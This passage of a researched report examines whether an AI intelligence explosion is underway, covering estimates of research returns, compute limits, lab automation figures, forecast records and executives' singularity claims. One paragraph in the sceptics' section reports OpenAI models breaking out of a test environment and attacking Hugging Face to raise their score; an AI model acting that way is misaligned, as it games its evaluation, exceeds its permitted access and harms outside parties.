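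Using a logarithmic scale does not change whether growth reaches infinity, because if a number becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Thorstad's observation is also more convincing where results have a natural unit, as in weather forecasting, where the useful range of forecasts has grown by only about one day per decade.

Thorstad's most general objection is that growth rarely accelerates for long, so predicting that AI will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude requires unusually strong evidence. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would continue all the way to physical limits, but a weaker reason to doubt a short one. A hundredfold gain in AI ability within a year, which is only two orders of magnitude, could still be too fast for people to follow.

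## Does AI research meet those conditions so far?

Nobody has shown that AI research meets those conditions. In the simplest model, self-improvement accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Most published estimates of r are somewhat above 1, but most of their ranges extend below it. AI companies report that AI does a fast-growing share of their research, yet the best models have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024.

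### How researchers estimate r

When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Few fields have good records of both effort and efficiency.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found the best data in computer chess. They had 255 measurements of the strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They counted every 100 rating points gained as about one doubling of efficiency, and measured research effort by the number of tests the project's developers ran each day.

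Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the amount of testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this method works only once growth has reached a steady state. A statistical model fitted to the whole record gives 0.83, which means that increasing testing by 23 percent a year would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. This estimate is uncertain, and the true value could be above 1. The tests also use a lot of computing power, so it is doubtful that they show what extra researchers would achieve.

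For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average time that efficiency took to double over a period of 4 to 21 years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers in the field. They estimated the doubling time indirectly for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. A study had reported that better algorithms helped these programs at least as much as better hardware, so they used the two-year doubling time from Moore's law.

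Later estimates often reuse this work. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, takes its value of about 1.25 from it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought both draw heavily on estimates from the same research group. Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. The table includes two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Tadepalli compares with his own.

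| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
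| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Three of the nine rows concern computer vision, so they don't independently confirm each other. Only the last two rows concern the kind of AI that companies now hope will do their research.

Tadepalli mainly measured how fast the computation that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions was falling. Combining this with estimates from training, he found that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is just above 1. But the laboratories' computing power was also growing, and some of the progress came from running more experiments. If all research inputs together tripled each year, his r would be 0.84.

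That tripling comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which also collects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. These range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. With inputs tripling each year, r could be anything from 0.4 to 2.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, more than learning everything else combined.

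Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could produce years of advances in months. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eth and Davidson. Li and colleagues give central estimates of 1.40 for λ, the effect of extra researchers, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. That makes r about 1.39.

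If λ were 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ cannot exceed 1. If λ were 1, r stayed at 1.39 and progress were smooth, Li and colleagues' illustrative runaway would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Even a high r is not enough if AI researchers run out of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies' mix of staff and computing changed with wages and computing prices.

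The two versions of the calculation give opposite answers. If the second input to research is raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means labour can replace computing easily. If the second input is the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean labour cannot replace experiments at all.

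The same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while a laboratory goes from spending equal amounts on staff and research computing to spending four times as much on computing as on staff. Meanwhile, each operation becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models grow so much that one full-size experiment becomes ten times more expensive.

After a tenfold fall in the price of an operation, the laboratory now buys 40 times as many operations per employee. This is an elasticity of 1.6, which suggests that an intelligence explosion on existing chips is possible. But the price of a full-size experiment has risen tenfold, and the laboratory runs only 40% as many per employee. That gives an elasticity of 0.4, which suggests that limited computing would hold an explosion back.

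Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has somewhat better data, but its result changed when they allowed for the size of the largest models, and it should not have. The second has a serious problem, because its data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs, the number of full-size experiments. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research computing to training computing for only one company in one year, and they assumed the same ratio of one to three everywhere, which made the number of full-size experiments the same in every observation.

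Even that ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years.

In the Forethought report, Davidson and Eth respond to the computing objection by arguing that the limit would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it, because better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for a related gain. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the supply of experiments would grow without new chips.

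This reply is weaker if the improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a level set by training compute. AI researchers could then discover excellent algorithms in small experiments, but the company would gain nothing from them until it could do a larger training run. Gundlach's results suggest that the gains from real algorithms also depend on training compute, though probably not to that extreme.

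### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which work Claude leads or how well.

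The sharp rise may also exaggerate the change in ability. A category counts only when it reaches the required level of automation, so a modest improvement could bring many categories up to that level within a few months.

The figure is still useful for checking other estimates. Tadepalli concludes that AI is taking over research tasks more than fast enough for an explosion, based on the length of task that AI can complete. He assumes that research tasks vary in length like METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the length AI can handle then lets it do 60 percent of the research that only people could do before. A rise from one hour to 16, about what METR has measured since early 2025, would leave people with less than 3 percent of the research that only they could do at the start.

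That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 26 percent, even though leading a whole category of work is a stricter standard than completing a task in half of all attempts. METR's tasks have clear goals, and real research probably includes more long, poorly defined work. Tadepalli's estimate for capability, 3.45 with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, is therefore probably too high. His estimate for efficiency matters more because it was the lower of the two in 80 percent of his simulations. Both estimates passed the threshold in 49 percent of the simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion.

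OpenAI measures how long its research agents work, and Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026 the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. But an agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach adds as much to this total as one that solves the problem. OpenAI noted that growing computing power makes the data harder to interpret and that people still have to steer the work. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

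Surveys suggest that AI has made workers much more productive, but such estimates can be badly wrong. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

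Anthropic reached a more cautious conclusion than these surveys in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2026. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

### Why more automation may not mean faster progress

Anthropic's two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 74 percent, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. If researchers could replace slow tasks with fast ones to the degree Tadepalli assumes, the limit would be about 2.2 times. AI also helps with work it does not lead, which would raise the limit, but agents need supervision and use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

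Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Much of that code may be for projects that nobody would previously have thought worth a programmer's time.

AI may also speed up only the easier parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computation and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would be rapid at first, then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process.

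AI may already be important to progress, even though progress is not accelerating. As ideas get harder to find, keeping a steady pace takes more research effort, and AI may be supplying effort that laboratories would otherwise have to get by hiring more people.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combined these pieces into a direct test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay the same.

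They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Based on how scores have risen with training compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume r is 1, so sustaining the next doubling requires twice the research effort. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles the effective research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

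The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent. Passing the test would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

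Even 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and it is for Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also covers only people's productivity, while research needs computing power too. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, making it four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, which is about 3 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. With algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent average.

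Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. Their conclusion is reasonable given the evidence, though plausible changes to two of its inputs would reverse it. They also think an acceleration would probably come first in work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve quickly at optimizing algorithms but more slowly at most other jobs.

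### What would acceleration look like?

If AI progress is accelerating, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index should rise by more points each year. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. The rate has changed little since then. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The speedup in 2024 came before AI did much research, so it is not good evidence of self-improvement.

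Ordinary growth in the inputs is enough to explain the index's current rate of increase. If the index responds to effective compute as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the recent twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute adds about 16 points a year, close to what Epoch AI observes.

An acceleration could still fail to show up in the index alone. If AI researchers doubled the pace of software progress, algorithms would become nine times as efficient each year instead of three. With training compute still growing fourfold a year, the index would rise by about 23 points a year. But if a shortage of money or electricity cut the growth of training compute to 1.5-fold at the same time, the index would rise by only about 17 points a year, and outsiders would hardly notice a difference.

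A better measure is the computation needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Cunningham and colleagues report that matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less training computation by 2026, an average improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. AI-driven acceleration would raise that yearly factor even if the laboratories' staff and chips grew no faster than before. Researchers would need to measure the factor for large models as well as small ones.

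Companies could also test the feedback directly. For example, a laboratory could randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, keep their computing budgets equal, and compare how much each group improved the next system. Repeating this with each new model would show whether a point on the index was adding more to research than before. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop a runaway.

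## What dates are forecast now, and how far can they be trusted?

Current forecasts for human-level AI, or a step towards it, range from 2028 to the next century. Few forecasters give a date for the technological singularity itself, although several technology executives claim it has already begun. Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts concern different events, and no group of forecasters has a good enough record to settle the rest.

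### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecaster | Made in | Event predicted | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | Progress resembles "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 at the latest | Did not happen |
| Turing | 1950 | A machine fools 30% of judges in the Turing test | 2000 | Not by then |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | Before the end of the twentieth century | Did not happen |
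| Moravec | 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer reaches 10¹³ operations per second | Before 2010 | Met in 2004 |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Not by then |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
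| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Hall | 2011 | AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2021 | Did not happen |

Vinge appears twice because his essay gave two dates. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, according to Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting. That period ended in 2023, but his range for the event itself runs until 2030. Moravec's date of 2040 comes from his 1998 book *Robot*. His *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the latest date.

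Moravec's hardware forecast succeeded, but every forecast of machine intelligence whose date has passed was too early. This record looks worse than it is, because only forecasts whose dates have passed can have failed by now. Someone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would arrive in 2100 may be just as wrong as Good, but nobody can know yet. Many past forecasters were too optimistic, but that doesn't show that today's forecasters are.

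### Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common.

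Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away and found that 34 of the 95 predictions placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away makes the subject seem urgent, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had noticed that colleagues who predicted mind uploading expected it at about the time they would turn 70. Kelly generalized this, claiming that people tend to predict a welcome technology for the latest date they could live to see. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the life expectancy of the people behind 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected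 death. If predictions were spread evenly over fifty years, 20 percent would fall in that ten-year window by chance.

The law therefore fails for human-level AI, at least in the strict form that Armstrong and Sotala tested. Their result is weak evidence about Maes's original observation, which was about mind uploading, because people have a more personal reason to hope for uploading than for AI in general.

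A mistake produced the study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

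Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

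The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference does not show which group is more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they studied the subject.

There is good reason to expect all of them to forecast poorly. Experts judge best when they make similar predictions many times and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which takes mainly time and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. Companies can estimate when they will finish a video game, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A date based on ever larger training runs assumes that human-level AI needs no new insight, and is only as reliable as that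 assumption.

In a later paper, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions in detail. Armstrong's summary, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reports that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

Forecasters now get more feedback than they did in 2012, because new benchmark results appear every month. These results show that experts can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that the median expert on its panel seemed to be substantially underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks.

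### Current forecasts and what they predict

The table gives median dates, meaning that the forecaster considers the event as likely to happen before the date as after it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | None | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | None | Mid-2030 |
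| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
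| AI Impacts, survey of AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, the same survey | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | The same | 2116 |

None of these events is a singularity. An automated coder, for example, could take over most of a company's programming years before AI could manage a hospital or choose good research directions.

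The two Metaculus dates show how much a forecast depends on how general AI is defined. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and explore every room of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the other question, the system must pass a longer, harder Turing test and also assemble a model car. Some of the four-year gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of robotics, and an intelligence explosion in software would not need robotics.

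The institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 assume that AGI arrives this century, so they need correcting before they are compared with the others. The panel's median probability that AGI arrives this century was 80 percent. Someone who accepts both that figure and the 2050 date should give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of 80 percent. The overall chance would reach 50 percent at a later date, when the chance that assumes arrival this century reaches 62.5 percent.

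The 69-year gap between the two median dates in AI Impacts' survey is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Researchers seem to imagine different things when they think about tasks and about jobs, so a question's wording can affect their forecasts more than their knowledge of AI does.

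The first of those dates was also unstable, moving from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents had not yet seen most of the progress this report describes, so their dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

Better definitions would not remove all disagreement. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society differ from sceptics mainly in their assumptions about history. For example, the two groups disagree about whether technological growth normally levels off and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. More technical knowledge might not change either side's mind. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar point about whether to welcome or fear the technology, attributing part of his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

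### What surveys ask about an intelligence explosion

Very few surveys cover an intelligence explosion. In one published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
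| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

So half of them thought the argument was at least about as likely to be right as wrong. Respondents also estimated how likely technological progress was to become about ten times as fast after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.

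The survey's median forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by about 2061. Combined with an 80 percent chance of tenfold faster progress within the next 30 years, this implies about a 40 percent chance of something close to a singularity by 2091. The estimate is rough because it treats median answers as if one person had given them all, and the survey is ten years old. It still shows that a researcher could expect human-level AI around the middle of the century and a singularity much later.

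### Extrapolating from METR's time horizons

The earliest dates for automated research rely heavily on METR's time horizons. To measure them, METR times skilled people on programming and research tasks, then has an AI system attempt the same tasks several times. METR then fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it works for two hours.

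If t is the length of a task and h is the 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k determines how steeply success falls. METR found in 2025 that the horizon for 80 percent success was about a fifth of the one for 50 percent, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. On that curve, a system with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about three hours and a 99 percent horizon of under five minutes. The last figure is only a rough indication, since few tests measure such high reliability well, but a long 50 percent horizon clearly does not mean that people can leave the system unsupervised.

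According to METR, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. The doubling time depends on the years included. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic are all around four months.

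The next table starts from 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and extends the fastest and slowest of these rates. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Task that AI completes half the time | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year | November 2027 | December 2029 |
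| Ten working years | September 2028 | September 2031 |

A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, so the length of task AI can complete would have to double about seven times. That takes 20 months at the faster rate and 45 months at the slower one. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach year-long tasks at 50 percent success in July 2028. Requiring 80 percent success adds 2.3 doublings, which moves the date to June 2028 at the faster rate and March 2031 at the slower one.

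METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Few of these tasks take people longer than a working day, so a strong system succeeds at most of the set and the 50 percent point depends on a handful of results. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The ends of that range are four doublings apart, which changes the date by about one year at the faster rate and two at the slower. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, which changes the dates by at most two months.

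The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, but growth in training compute may run into limits of money and electricity around 2029. No one knows which horizon would amount to human-level AI, either. Because METR's tasks have clear goals, a system could reach a one-year horizon on the test and still fail at a year of research.

Some people point to the pace of new models instead. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model and 73 to the one after. But companies decide when to release a model and what to call it, so a company could shorten the gaps without progressing any faster by dividing the same improvement among six releases instead of two.

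### Has the singularity already begun?

On the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) contrasts this claim with Kurzweil's idea of the singularity as an unmistakable break. Altman had described a gradual change in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, with each new ability soon becoming routine. He distinguished a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement from an AI that rewrites its own code without help.

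Altman therefore means something close to the steady exponential trend that Yudkowsky identified as one of the word's three senses. This makes his claim hard to refute, because a smooth trend has no point at which the singularity begins. Someone could have made the same claim in 2016 or could make it in 2036.

Elon Musk has not defined what he means by the singularity. In January 2026 he posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity" (quoted in Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*). In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances. Marcus notes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had also promised AGI by 2025.

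Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the weaker claim in May that a singularity was still to come, saying humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, Hassabis compared present AI agents to a dress rehearsal.

The easiest claim to examine comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), an issue of his newsletter, contains the text of a lecture he gave at Oxford in May and a short story about what a good singularity might be like. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports that he thought AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028. In October he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok that the singularity had begun that year ("The singularity is here," quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder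 Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026).

Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, explains that Clark was using a definition he attributed to Vinge, in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 papers written by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians expected to need months or years to work through them. People are evidently struggling to keep up in that field, but one large release does not show that this pace will last. Mathematics is also unusual because computers can check many of its results, while biologists still have to wait for their experiments.

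Clark also described an extreme scenario in which US output reaches $44 trillion in 2030, up from about $30.8 trillion. According to the report *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), this scenario assumes AI keeps improving. Output would have to grow about 9.4 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in a little under eight years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but people could keep up with the change. In Hanson's account of a new growth era, by contrast, output would double within months.

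Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Kahn reports that the number of new companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service had more than doubled, and that the median new customer earned 50 percent more than the previous year's median customer had at the same stage. This is some evidence that AI helps people start businesses, but not that AI is improving itself or that the future has become unpredictable. The Collisons themselves called the word "singularity" "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

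All of these people lead companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress in AI. At the time of Clark's lecture, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to two trillion dollars, according to the Polish news site TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*. Their evidence therefore needs careful checking, but the financial interest doesn't show that they are insincere. Clark used the same lecture to ask governments for strict rules, which could cost his company money. The executives also know about unreleased models and may have evidence from them that outsiders can't assess until it is published.

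### The sceptics' answers

Gary Marcus concluded that AI meets none of the usual definitions of the singularity. People have not merged with machines, no machine far surpasses every human intellect, and people can still switch AI off. He expects no singularity this decade and thinks there may never be a single moment that fits the name, though he considers superintelligence possible later. He called Hassabis's term "foothills" a safer description.

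Marcus's strongest evidence concerns Good's definition. In a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, he listed ten things that AI as good as the best people should be able to do, including writing prize-winning books and making major scientific discoveries. By his count, AI in July 2026 could do at most two. Because he is a party to the bet, his count needs independent checking. An AI could also start an intelligence explosion without being able to write a good novel. Marcus also points out that companies that replaced workers with AI have been rehiring. This shows AI is less useful than some employers hoped, but it is weak evidence about AI research.

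Much of the argument in July was about an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the site to get a better score. The author James Barrat took the attack as a sign that AI had escaped human control. Marcus replied that people had started the test with the usual safeguards switched off. The technology analyst Brian Jackson argued that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The definitions by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil don't require this. An AI could start an intelligence explosion by following an instruction to build a better AI.

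Shivam reports that Altman expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited this timetable against Altman because it is hard to reconcile with runaway self-improvement having already begun. Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from experience. He added that people living through the singularity might not be able to tell when it begins, much as someone falling into a large black hole notices nothing special at its edge.

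Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disputes the method behind most early dates. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world works, largely from video, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.

LeCun often compares a large language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text, yet the child understands objects and movement better than the model does. The comparison is weakened because most of what the eyes send is repetitive and because children born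 blind also become intelligent. LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he doubted that any future version could learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but models soon answered such questions correctly.

LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds the alternative he recommends. If he is right, METR's trend should level off before AI can do everything a researcher does. But human-level AI would not necessarily arrive late, because the large laboratories could adopt his methods if they worked.

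### How deliberate slowdowns change the date

Dates extrapolated from a trend assume that developers will continue as before, but in 2026 they sometimes paused training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models, and OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

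A short pause has little effect on forecasts that span decades. If one company stops for two weeks, its later models arrive at most two weeks late, and perhaps less, because its researchers can continue planning and it can keep installing chips. Its rivals may not stop at all. A lasting reduction in speed matters far more. If human-level AI is four years away at the present pace, it would take eight years if every developer worked at half speed from now on, or six if they slowed down only after two years.

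Forecasts depend partly on whether governments would enforce a slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow development if automated research began to outpace institutions. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Suppose a forecaster thinks that without a slowdown, human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the end of 2037. The median is then the start of 2033. If there is also a 30 percent chance of an agreement that delays it by ten years, the median moves to early 2035 and the average date moves back by three years. A forecaster who leaves out the agreement is predicting only when human-level AI would arrive without a slowdown. AI Impacts asked researchers for a similar conditional forecast by telling them to assume that science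 would continue without major disruption.

*AI 2040*, a sequel to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, recommends an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. That date is part of the plan, not a new estimate of when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. *FP! Week In Review #41* (Faster, Please!) criticizes the plan's economics as absurd because output grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037.

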